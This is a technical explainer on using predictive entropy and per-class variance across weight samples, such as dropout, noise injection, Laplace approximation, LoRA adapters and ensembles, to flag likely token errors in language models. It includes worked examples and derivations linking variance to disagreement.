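# Predictive entropy and per-class variance as warnings of token errors in language models

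## Next-token probabilities, uncertainty and calibration

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability may fall almost entirely on one continuation or spread over dozens. A wide spread looks like doubt, and because these models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, researchers have tried to use the spread as a warning that an output may be wrong. Two such warnings are entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the alternatives, and variance, which measures how much the probabilities change when someone alters the model slightly and runs it again on the same text.

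### Tokens, logits and softmax

Language models process text as tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Token boundaries need not follow spelling or grammar. For example, a model may receive the name DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

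Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, called the next-token distribution. A good model gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one and "Paris" an even lower one. These three candidates come from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026).

The model arrives at these probabilities in two steps, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through with small numbers. First the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers and compares that list with a learned list for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison gives every token a raw score, its logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The second step, the softmax function, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that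 the results are positive and sum to one:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where z_v is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary held only "Berlin", "Bonn", "Paris" and "a", with the logits that Hydari and Iqbal use: 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, their sum is 19.13, and the probabilities come out at 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. (A real model would favour Berlin far more strongly.)

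A separate procedure, the decoder, then chooses a token. A greedy decoder takes the most probable one. A sampling decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, and in this toy case would pick "Paris" about one time in seven. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different words even though the prediction is the same. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the calculation is deterministic once the input, the numerical conditions and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are fixed. One context then yields one distribution, no matter how many tokens the decoder draws from it. Getting several distributions for the same position, and so a variance, requires several versions of the model, or weight samples.

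### Entropy

Entropy condenses a distribution into one number:

H = −Σ_v p(v) ln p(v)

The term −ln p(v) is the surprise at seeing token v, which is zero for a certain token and large for an improbable one. Entropy is the average surprise over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. That maximum is 1.39 nats for four tokens and 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000. The toy distribution for the capital of Germany has an entropy of 0.96 nats, the same as an even choice among about 2.6 tokens. High entropy means that the model spreads probability across many tokens and none is clearly the most likely.

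Entropy alone does not determine how likely the top token is to be wrong. A distribution with two tokens at 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does one with 0.9 on one token and the remaining 0.1 divided evenly among forty others. If those probabilities match real frequencies, the top token is wrong half the time in the first case and one time in ten in the second. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that entropy can be the same whether probability is spread across many continuations or concentrated on two.

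Entropy also depends on the temperature, a number by which developers often divide the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the toy distribution and lowers its entropy to 0.48 nats, while a temperature of 2 flattens it and raises the entropy to 1.24 nats. "Berlin" remains the most probable token at both temperatures. An entropy threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore of little use at another.

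Papers use "predictive entropy" in two senses. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses it for the entropy of the distribution from one ordinary run, which is more precisely called single-pass entropy. Other authors reserve it for the entropy of a prediction averaged over several weight samples, which is what it means from here on.

### Why a prediction spreads out

Uncertainty is aleatoric when several continuations are possible and more knowledge would not reduce them to one. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of each token, uses the example "Name a city in the UK?" London, Leeds and Cardiff are all correct, so even a model with unlimited training data would have to divide its probability among them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives a purely aleatoric example, a fair coin, for which no amount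 of context or training improves on a forecast of 50% heads.

A model can also be uncertain about a question with one right answer if it never learned that answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The spread in these answers reflects epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from missing knowledge and learning the date would remove it. Such gaps are not rare. By the paper's analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

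Entropy does not distinguish uncertainty among several correct tokens from uncertainty about which token is correct. Suppose one model, asked to name a British city, spreads its probability evenly over fifty of them, and another, asked for a person's birthday, spreads it evenly over fifty dates, with a single token for each city and each date. Both predictions have an entropy of 3.9 nats, although all fifty cities are correct answers and at most one of the dates is.

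Token entropy can also reflect uncertainty about wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France may begin its reply with "Paris", "It's" or "The", all leading to the same answer. The first token can therefore have considerable entropy even when the answer is not in doubt. This problem disappears when the entire answer is a single token, such as a letter from A to D in a multiple-choice test.

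Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, answering 2 or 3, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, counts letters reliably. More text alone might not reduce DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty, but using a better model evidently does. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe two schools that would give different answers on whether such uncertainty is reducible. One counts as aleatoric any uncertainty that remains for the best model of a given type, even with infinite data. The other counts only uncertainty that no model of any type could remove.

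Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the plausible models, but close to its minimum if it is defined as the number of models still plausible. Measures that compare weight samples use the first definition, so they rely on the assumption that ignorance makes plausible models disagree.

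### Calibration and discrimination

A token's probability is useful as a warning only if it is related to whether the token is correct. It can be related in two ways, and a model can have either without the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, explain it with a weather forecaster, an example that goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid. When the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. For language models, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use a strict version called full calibration. Across all the contexts in which the model makes exactly the same prediction, each token should come next as often as predicted. For example, a token given a 70% probability should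 come next in 70% of those contexts.

Full calibration gives entropy a precise meaning. Within each such group of contexts, the real next tokens occur at the predicted rates, so the average surprise at them equals the entropy of the prediction. Averaging over the groups, the model's mean entropy equals its mean surprise on real text, which is the loss that training minimises. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then split this quantity in two:

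mean entropy = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q)

Here X is the context, Y is the next token and q is the model's prediction. Entropy is the sum of the two terms. The first is the uncertainty about the next token that remains given everything the context reveals, so it is aleatoric. The second is the information about the next token that the context contains but the prediction leaves out, so it is epistemic.

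There is good reason to expect a model trained only to predict text to be roughly calibrated. If the model gives too much or too little total probability to the outputs it rates above some threshold, then multiplying those outputs' probabilities by some common factor and rescaling all probabilities to sum to one would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the absolute slope of the loss with respect to this factor equals the miscalibration at that threshold, so once training has reduced this slope to zero, no miscalibration remains there. This is weaker than full calibration because it covers only whole outputs and a single threshold. The argument also does not extend to post-training, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, where developers optimise for something other than predicting text.

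Yet calibration alone is a weak requirement. A model could ignore the context and always predict the overall frequencies of tokens in the language. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, this model gives "the" a probability of 5% after "The capital of Germany is" and after every other text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues observe that such a model is fully calibrated, because it makes the same prediction in every context and, across all contexts, each token appears at exactly its predicted rate. Its entropy is also the same everywhere, so we could know its average error rate and still be unable to tell which of its tokens are more likely to be wrong.

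It lacks discrimination, the ability of a score to rank wrong outputs above right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct case. Random guessing gives 0.5. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, show that calibration and discrimination are independent with an example of two answers, one right and one wrong. A model that gives each a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated, since half its answers are right, but it cannot tell them apart. A model that gives the wrong answer 0.9 and the right one 0.99 ranks them perfectly but is badly overconfident.

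Of these two failures, poor discrimination is more serious. Anyone with a set of answers marked right or wrong can correct the overconfident model by learning that 0.9 tends to mean "wrong" and 0.99 tends to mean "right". The other two answers both have a probability of 0.5, so no adjustment of the probabilities can separate them. Discrimination therefore comes first in judging a warning signal, although much of the signal's practical value depends on calibration.

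A language model can be calibrated on tokens without being calibrated about facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two. These models were naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly produced gibberish.

### What a useful warning must do

A warning signal must rise before errors and stay low otherwise. It must also convert into an error rate, so that users can tell how often outputs with a given score are wrong. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) applies similar criteria to uncertainty scores, evaluating their discrimination, calibration and use in selective prediction, where a model answers only when the risk score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that a score stops separating right from wrong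 whenever it carries little information about correctness, however well it measures something else.

The conversion from entropy to error rate must hold on new text, which is hard to achieve. At an entropy of 3.9 nats, a model may make almost no errors on requests like "Name a city in the UK" but be almost always wrong on obscure birthdays. An error rate learned on one mixture of questions can therefore be badly wrong on another, even with the same model, temperature and formula.

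The first candidate signal is predictive entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread across tokens after averaging the next-token distributions of several weight samples. Entropy can also be high for harmless reasons, so it is a useful warning only if errors on real text are common enough at high-entropy positions and rare enough elsewhere. It misses confident errors, in which the model gives high probability to a wrong output.

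The second candidate is per-class variance, which measures how much a single token's probability differs between weight samples. It might isolate the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a variance-based measure for that part. If every weight sample divides its probability among British cities in the same way, the entropy is high but the variance is zero. If each weight sample puts nearly all its probability on a different birthday, both are high. The question is whether variance detects errors that entropy misses, or at least separates dangerous high-entropy positions from harmless ones.

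Four idealised cases show what the two signals could and could not do.

| Case | Predictions of the weight samples | Predictive entropy | Per-class variance | Error likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city in the UK | All show the same spread over cities | High | Low | No |
| Unknown birthday, samples differ | Each is sure of a different date | High | High | Yes |
| Unknown birthday, samples agree | All show the same spread over dates | High | Low | Yes |
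| Shared misconception | All are sure of the same wrong token | Low | Low | Yes |

Variance is useful only when the weight samples differ. When they share a misconception, both entropy and variance stay low. The two signals also can't distinguish a birthday about which all the samples are uncertain in the same way from a harmless request to name any city. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues likewise point out that in ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models, no measure of disagreement can detect errors that all the members share. How much variance can add to entropy therefore depends on how often missing knowledge makes the weight samples contradict one another, which in turn depends on how the samples are produced.

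## Drawing several predictions for the same token

"Sampled predictions" has two meanings. For a given token position, a researcher can keep the model fixed and draw a token from its next-token distribution many times, or alter the model's weights several times and record the whole distribution each time. Both methods allow a variance to be computed, but only the variance from altered weights contains information that a single ordinary run lacks.

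### Sampling tokens and sampling weights

The toy distribution for the capital of Germany gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.637. If we draw 100 tokens from it and record 1 for each "Berlin" and 0 for anything else, the average of these numbers will be close to 0.637 and their variance close to 0.637 × (1 − 0.637) = 0.231. Both values follow from the exact probability that the softmax already gives. Averaging 100 draws is a poor way to recover that probability, since the result is typically off by about 0.05.

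Weight samples are different. Let p_m(v) be the probability that weight sample m gives to token v, and suppose that "Berlin" averages 0.5 across the samples. Perhaps every sample gives it 0.5, or perhaps half of them give it 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The per-class variance is zero in the first case and 0.16 in the second, although the average is the same. Drawing tokens would not reveal the difference. If we picked a weight sample at random before each draw, "Berlin" would come up half the time in both cases. The law of total variance shows why:

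p̄(v)(1 − p̄(v)) = mean over m of p_m(v)(1 − p_m(v)) + variance over m of p_m(v)

where p̄(v) is the average probability. The left side is the variance of the ones and zeros. On the right, it splits into the randomness of drawing a token from a given weight sample and the per-class variance. When the samples agree, the split is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and when they are divided it is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. A single fixed model has only one p_m(v), so the last term is zero however little the model knows.

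Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* that using entropy to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge requires comparing several sets of weights. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the distinction. When they raised the decoding temperature of a small Llama model on competition mathematics problems, the average entropy of the individual weight samples rose markedly, but the disagreement between the samples barely changed.

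Repeated sampling from a fixed model cannot provide a per-class variance, but it is useful for whole answers, because no single next-token distribution gives the probability of a long answer.

### Dropout and random noise

In theory, weight samples should come from a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over all possible weights that favours those that fit the training data well. Edeling and Coveney (2026) point out in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* that computing it exactly is infeasible for a large network. Every practical method replaces it with something simpler, and the user has to choose how far the samples spread.

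One simple shortcut uses dropout, a training technique that sets a random fraction of a network's internal values to zero at each step so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass uses a different random set of zeros and acts as a different weight sample, with no further training required. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) applied it to five open-weight models answering arithmetic word problems. As they added passes, predictive entropy rose and levelled off after about five, while the average entropy of the individual passes hardly changed. Five passes take about five times as much computation as one.

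The dropout rate is an arbitrary setting. For each model and question set, Ma and colleagues tried rates of 10%, 15% and 20% on 100 questions with known answers. They turned disagreement between passes into a confidence score and measured the average gap between that score and actual accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the gap was 0.16 at a rate of 10% and 0.51 at 15%. On the more difficult GSMHard, the same model had its smallest gap, 0.14, at 20%, compared with 0.31 at 10%. A higher rate generally makes the passes disagree more, so a rate that suits hard questions can greatly overstate the risk on easy ones. Also, a model trained without dropout has not been trained to make predictions that are robust to missing values.

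Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the weights themselves. Their method alters the query and key matrices in each attention layer, which determine how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. For a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, they compute

W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

The columns of U′ are the r′ output directions in which W₀ acts most strongly, obtained from its singular value decomposition. The matrix ε has n rows and r′ columns of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. By default, r′ is 8 and σ is 0.1. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the method draws about 33,000 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. It needs no training. Zhang and colleagues use only two weight samples per estimate by default, so a per-class variance computed from them would depend only on the difference between two probabilities.

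They chose σ by experiment. On GSM8K, average uncertainty rose steadily with σ up to about 0.2 and then jumped, which they take as a sign that the altered weights had moved too far from the trained ones. With very little noise, disagreement was not meaningfully better than the answer's own log-probability at warning of errors. Between these extremes, the noise is small enough that each probability changes roughly in proportion to σ, so doubling σ roughly quadruples the variance at every position and barely changes the order of the positions. AUROC depends only on that order, but a variance threshold has to be set for a particular σ.

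A more basic objection is that the noise, which Zhang and colleagues treat as an approximation to the posterior, has the same scale whether a fact appeared in the training data a thousand times or never. Strictly, the resulting variance measures how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the weights. It indicates missing knowledge only if predictions based on little evidence are also more sensitive to those changes, which is plausible but needs testing.

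### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation takes the shape of the noise from the training data. After training, the weights lie near a minimum of the loss. A small step away raises the loss sharply in some directions, which means that the data determine the weights closely there, and hardly at all in others. The approximation is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, narrow in the steep directions and wide in the flat ones. In Edeling and Coveney's version, the variance in direction j is

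σ_j² = 1 / (βλ_j + 1/σ₀²)

where λ_j is the curvature of the loss in that direction, σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and β is the weight given to the data. They keep only a few of the steepest directions, which makes the calculation possible for large networks. The model needs no retraining, but someone has to measure the curvature on training data, which outsiders often do not have.

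The same network can look certain or uncertain depending on the choice of β. Standard Bayesian reasoning makes β proportional to the number of training examples, whereas Edeling and Coveney prefer a version that leaves that number out. If λ_j and σ₀² are both 1, setting β = 1 gives a variance of 0.5, but with 1,000 examples the standard rule gives β = 1,000 and a variance of about 0.001. In one of their tests, a network with about a million weights predicted the strength of concrete. Their preferred scaling needed three directions for its 90% intervals to cover 90% of held-out cases. Under the standard scaling, the intervals covered only about 60% even with fifty directions. Science writer Roger Highfield, Coveney's co-author, cautions in *How Science Works* (2026) that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect hallucinations in a chatbot.

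Sampling the weights takes a separate pass for each draw, and Edeling and Coveney used 1,000 draws to fit a simple curve. A shortcut puts the noise directly on the logits. For small changes in the weights, the logits change almost linearly, so Gaussian noise on the weights becomes Gaussian noise on the logits:

z = z₀ + Lξ, with LLᵀ = JΣJᵀ

Here z₀ holds the ordinary logits, Σ is the covariance of the weights, J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and ξ is a list of independent standard normal numbers. Applying the softmax to each z gives one sampled prediction. After one pass through the model and the calculation of the derivatives, further draws take almost no computation.

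The difficulty is the size of JΣJᵀ, which has a row and a column for every token. It has 16 entries for a multiple-choice question with four options and ten billion for a vocabulary of 100,000. Keeping only the diagonal would save memory but distort the result. Noise that shifts all logits by the same amount cancels in the softmax, but a diagonal matrix would treat it as independent noise, which does not cancel.

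Another option is to sample only the output layer, which holds the learned list for each token. The rest of the network then runs once, and each draw repeats only the final comparison. Huang (2025), in *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations*, did this for two very small language models, using a mixture of Gaussians around the trained weights and averaging 128 to 200 draws per prediction. On a few toy sentences, the draws were nearly identical. Averaging them raised the mean entropy only from 0.062 to 0.065 nats, and individual draws mostly continued a prompt as the original model did, even though that model predicted about a quarter of the tokens wrongly. Low variance is therefore evidence that a prediction is correct only if the samples are spread widely enough that their predictions could differ.

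### Adapters and separately trained models

Developers can also get different predictions for a token through training, instead of adding noise to a finished model. The most efficient way is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W₀ and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. The adapted matrix is W₀ + BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and r is small. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) gives the number of trainable parameters as r × (d_out + d_in), where d_out and d_in are the numbers of rows and columns of W₀. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, that is about 131,000 parameters, or 0.8% of the number in W₀.

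A Bayesian adapter replaces the trained values of A, B or both with a distribution learned from the fine-tuning data. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes drawing several adapters from that distribution and averaging their predictions. According to *BaRA* (2026), the BLoB method learns the average adapter and its spread in a single fine-tuning run, Laplace-LoRA adds a Laplace approximation after fine-tuning, and SWAG-LoRA needs extra passes to estimate the spread. All three require assumptions about the form of the distribution and its prior.

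*BaLoRA* (2026) claims that its Bayesian adapter adds no overhead at inference. This holds for the mean prediction, because the average adapter can be merged into the original weights. Measuring variance still takes several passes, because a merged model gives only one distribution per position. *BaLoRA* does improve on fixed noise by using a small extra network to adjust the scale of the noise to each input.

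Another option is to train several adapters and treat each as a weight sample. Riaz and colleagues trained five adapters for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B while it searched for better solutions to mathematical optimisation problems. Adapters trained together on the same data tend to become similar, so the researchers added a penalty to keep them different. The strength of that penalty is another arbitrary setting.

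*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) equates the spread across sampled adapters with epistemic uncertainty. That claim is too broad, because every adapter is added to the same frozen model. If the frozen model learned a false birthday in pretraining and the fine-tuning data never mention it, all the adapted versions are likely to repeat it.

Separately trained models avoid this shared base. Developers train the same architecture several times from different random starting weights, with the data in a different order or with different data. They have to choose the number of models and what should differ between them, but not a noise scale. Training and storing the models is the obstacle, because five models take five full training runs, and five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model occupy about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with 16 gigabytes plus a little extra for five adapters. Existing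 models from different developers are a poor substitute because they usually divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token.

| Method | What varies | What must be trained | Passes over the text | Main arbitrary setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout at inference | Which internal values are zero | Nothing | About 5 | Dropout rate |
| Low-rank noise | Query and key weights | Nothing | 2 by default | Noise scale σ |
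| Laplace, sampled weights | Weights in a few directions | Nothing, but requires curvature on training data | One per draw | Weight of the data, β |
| Laplace, noise on logits | Logits | Nothing, but requires curvature on training data | One, plus derivatives | Weight of the data, β |
| Bayesian adapter | Adapter weights | One adapter and its spread | One per draw | Prior and form of the distribution |
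| Several adapters | Adapter weights | Every adapter | One per adapter | Number of adapters and the penalty keeping them apart |
| Separate models | All weights | Every model in full | One per model | Number of models and how they differ |

### Rescoring a frozen text

Predictions from different weight samples are comparable only if they continue the same text. The fixed-prefix procedure ensures this:

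1. Generate an answer once with the ordinary weights, and save its tokens.
2. Freeze the prompt and the answer.
3. Run every weight sample over the frozen text, without letting it choose any tokens.
4. At each position t, collect the distributions p_m(v | x, y_<t), where x is the prompt and y_<t is the part of the answer before t.

When the text is fixed, any difference between the distributions at a position comes from the weights alone. Ma and colleagues generate the text with dropout off and rescore it with dropout on. Zhang and colleagues also generate with the unaltered weights. Riaz and colleagues alternate between five adapters during generation but score every text with all five, so each token has five predictions.

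Rescoring is also faster than generating text, because a model has to generate tokens one after another but can compute the distributions for all positions of a finished text in one parallel pass. Memory may become the bottleneck. Five weight samples, 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 yield 500 million probabilities, about 2 gigabytes at four bytes each. Riaz and colleagues therefore process the text in chunks. The tokens themselves also need to be saved, because converting the answer to plain text and back can split it into different tokens and shift the positions.

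If each weight sample instead generated its own answer, the answers could be compared for meaning but not token by token. For a question about the capital of France, one answer might begin "Paris is the capital" and another "The capital is Paris". From the second position on, each prediction would follow a different text, so their variance would reflect differences in wording as well as in weights. Even one extra word would shift all later positions.

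Keeping the text fixed also means that the predictions can agree on a token that follows from an earlier mistake. Suppose a solution contains the false step "7 × 8 = 54" and continues "54 + 6 =". Every weight sample may now give "60" a probability close to one, because it follows correctly from the false step. Ma and colleagues point out that answer tokens can be highly probable after faulty reasoning, and that a fixed text does not capture uncertainty over alternative lines of reasoning. In this example, a warning would have to come at "54", where the error occurs.

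### What access to the model allows

Anyone with enough computing power can use most of these methods on a model with open weights. Noise and dropout need only the model, adapters also need fine-tuning data, and the Laplace approximation needs data to measure curvature. Separate training runs require the resources of a developer. Ma and colleagues studied only open-weight models because they needed token probabilities and control over dropout.

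Users usually access commercial models through an interface that accepts and returns text. Many of these interfaces give log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, or for none, and this can differ between models from the same provider. Users cannot alter the weights this way, so they cannot obtain weight samples or a per-class variance. To rescore a frozen text even once, they need an interface that returns probabilities for text they supply, not just for text the model generates.

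A short list of top log-probabilities is enough to estimate single-pass entropy. Let k be the number of tokens listed, V the size of the vocabulary and r the total probability of the unlisted tokens. The unlisted tokens add between −r ln r and −r ln r + r ln(V − k) to the entropy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and five listed tokens, the gap between these bounds is 0.12 nats if the list covers 99% of the probability, but 2.3 nats if it covers 80%. The estimate is therefore least precise when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, which is when a warning matters most.

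Without log-probabilities, users can only send the same request repeatedly and count the results. A token with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 attempts. The counts also reflect the temperature and other decoding settings the provider applies.

One way around these limits is to rescore a closed model's answer with weight samples of an open model, which is possible because the fixed-prefix procedure separates writing from scoring. The resulting entropy and variance may still help to find errors, but they measure the open model's uncertainty about the text rather than the closed model's uncertainty when it wrote the answer.

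## Computing entropy and per-class variance from the samples

Rescoring a fixed text with several samples of the model's weights produces several next-token distributions at every position. Predictive entropy and per-class variance summarise these distributions differently, but a few lines of algebra connect them and show that neither can detect certain errors, whatever the model or data.

### Formulas and three cases

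Let M be the number of weight samples and p_m(v) the probability that sample m gives to token v at one position. The averaged distribution is

p̄(v) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(v)

and the other quantities are:

- Predictive entropy: H(p̄) = −Σ_v p̄(v) ln p̄(v)
- Mean sample entropy: (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)
- Disagreement: D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)
- Per-class variance: Var(v) = (1/M) Σ_m (p_m(v) − p̄(v))²

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average of the sampled distributions, while mean sample entropy is the average of their individual entropies. Both measures are single numbers, as is disagreement, but per-class variance is a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary.

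Three cases, each with four weight samples and two possible tokens, show how entropy and per-class variance behave. In case A, all four samples give each token a probability of 0.5. In case B, two samples give the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other two give 0.1 and 0.9. In case C, all four give 0.98 and 0.02.

| Case | Averaged distribution | Predictive entropy | Mean sample entropy | Disagreement | Variance of each token |
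|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |

Predictive entropy cannot separate A from B, because both average to an even split. Disagreement and variance can, because the samples conflict only in B. Every measure is low for C, but the values would be the same if the token at 0.98 were wrong, because none of the formulas depends on which token is correct.

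Disagreement can also be written as

D = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_v p_m(v) ln(p_m(v) / p̄(v))

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of sample m from the average. It is the extra surprise, in nats, from predicting tokens with p̄ when they follow p_m. In case B, tokens drawn from p_m have an average surprise of 0.325 nats under p_m and 0.693 under p̄, a difference of 0.368. D is also called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *HEPUKE* (Shang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare the structure of particle-physics programs that a language model writes along different paths.

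Since p̄(v) is at least p_m(v)/M, the logarithm above is at most ln M, so disagreement cannot exceed 0.69 nats with two samples or 1.39 nats with four. It also cannot exceed predictive entropy, because mean sample entropy is never negative. Low predictive entropy therefore guarantees low disagreement, as Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*.

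These calculations assume that we average probabilities, and averaging logits gives a different result. If there are only two possible tokens, and one sample gives the first a probability of 0.99 while another gives it 0.5, the average probability is 0.745 and the entropy is 0.57 nats. Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax gives 0.909 and 0.31 nats. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly use this second average, the geometric pool, and measure disagreement as the mean divergence of the pool from the members. They prefer this measure because it equals the difference between the average member's loss and the pool's loss. It nearly equals D when the samples differ only slightly, but in case B it is 0.51 and D is 0.368, so a threshold chosen for one measure does not suit the other.

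### Splitting a token's variance

The split of a token's total variance into a part from drawing the token and a part from the weights takes two lines. For one token, with v left out:

mean of p_m(1 − p_m) = p̄ − mean of p_m²

Var = mean of p_m² − p̄²

Adding the lines cancels the mean of the squares:

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p_m(1 − p_m) + Var

In case B, p_m(1 − p_m) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for every sample, so the split is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16.

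Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, read the three terms as the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about one class. They justify this with a forecasting problem in which someone states a probability that "Berlin" comes next and is scored by squared error. The best forecast is p̄, with an expected loss of p̄(1 − p̄). Someone who knew which weight sample was right would forecast p_m instead, with an expected loss of p_m(1 − p_m). The variance is the expected reduction in loss from that knowledge, which in case B lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.09. Under logarithmic loss, the same reasoning gives entropy as the total and disagreement as the reduction, for the yes-or-no question of whether this token comes next. The interpretation depends on one of the samples being right. If all of them are wrong, knowing which one to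 follow doesn't help, and the variance doesn't measure the size of the error.

The split also sets a ceiling. The mean of p_m(1 − p_m) cannot be negative, so

Var ≤ p̄(1 − p̄)

with equality only when every sample gives the token a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The ceiling is 0.25 at p̄ = 0.5, 0.0475 at 0.95 and 0.0099 at 0.99.

The limit on variance matters most for confident errors. If the samples give a false date an average probability of 0.99, the variance of that probability cannot exceed 0.0099, however much the samples differ. Predictive entropy is also low in this case. As all samples approach certainty about the same token, both measures approach zero, whether the token is right or wrong. Drawing more weight samples would not help, because the limit does not depend on M. Confident samples produce high values only when they favor different tokens, and then their average is no longer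 confident.

The ceiling also makes variance partly repeat what entropy measures. With two tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. Suppose that altering the weights typically moves this gap by 0.2 at every position. The variance is then about 0.0025 at p = 0.5 and about 0.000015 at p = 0.98, or 160 times smaller. Ranking positions by variance would give the same order as ranking them by entropy, even though the gap moves equally at all of them. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, call this effect boundary suppression.

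One remedy is to divide each variance by its ceiling. The result is the share of the total that comes from the weights, which is 64% in case B and zero in cases A and C. This share does not detect confident errors on which the samples agree. When a prediction is nearly certain, the share is also a ratio of two tiny numbers, so small numerical errors can change it greatly.

### How variance and disagreement are related

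Disagreement is close to a weighted sum of the per-class variances. To see this, take one token's contribution to the entropy, h(p) = −p ln p, and expand it around the average p̄:

h(p_m) ≈ h(p̄) + h′(p̄)(p_m − p̄) − (p_m − p̄)² / (2p̄)

Averaging over the samples removes the middle term, because deviations from the average sum to zero, and turns the squared deviation into the variance. Summing over tokens gives

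mean sample entropy ≈ H(p̄) − ½ Σ_v Var(v)/p̄(v)

and therefore

D ≈ ½ Σ_v Var(v)/p̄(v)

In case B the right side is ½ × (0.16/0.5 + 0.16/0.5) = 0.32, which is 13% below the exact value of 0.368. The approximation improves as the samples move closer together. For samples of 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6, it gives 0.0200, and the exact value is 0.0201.

Smith and Gal had earlier connected variance with disagreement in classifiers that use dropout. They wanted to explain why the variance of the predicted probabilities, which they regarded as an ad hoc measure, could detect images altered to fool a network. They replaced ln p with p − 1 in the formula for disagreement, which leaves the plain sum Σ_v Var(v) as the leading term. The version with the factor 1/(2p̄) comes from Toure and Stephens, who expand the entropy itself. Both versions give 0.32 in case B, but only because p̄ is 0.5 for both tokens,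 which makes the factor equal to one.

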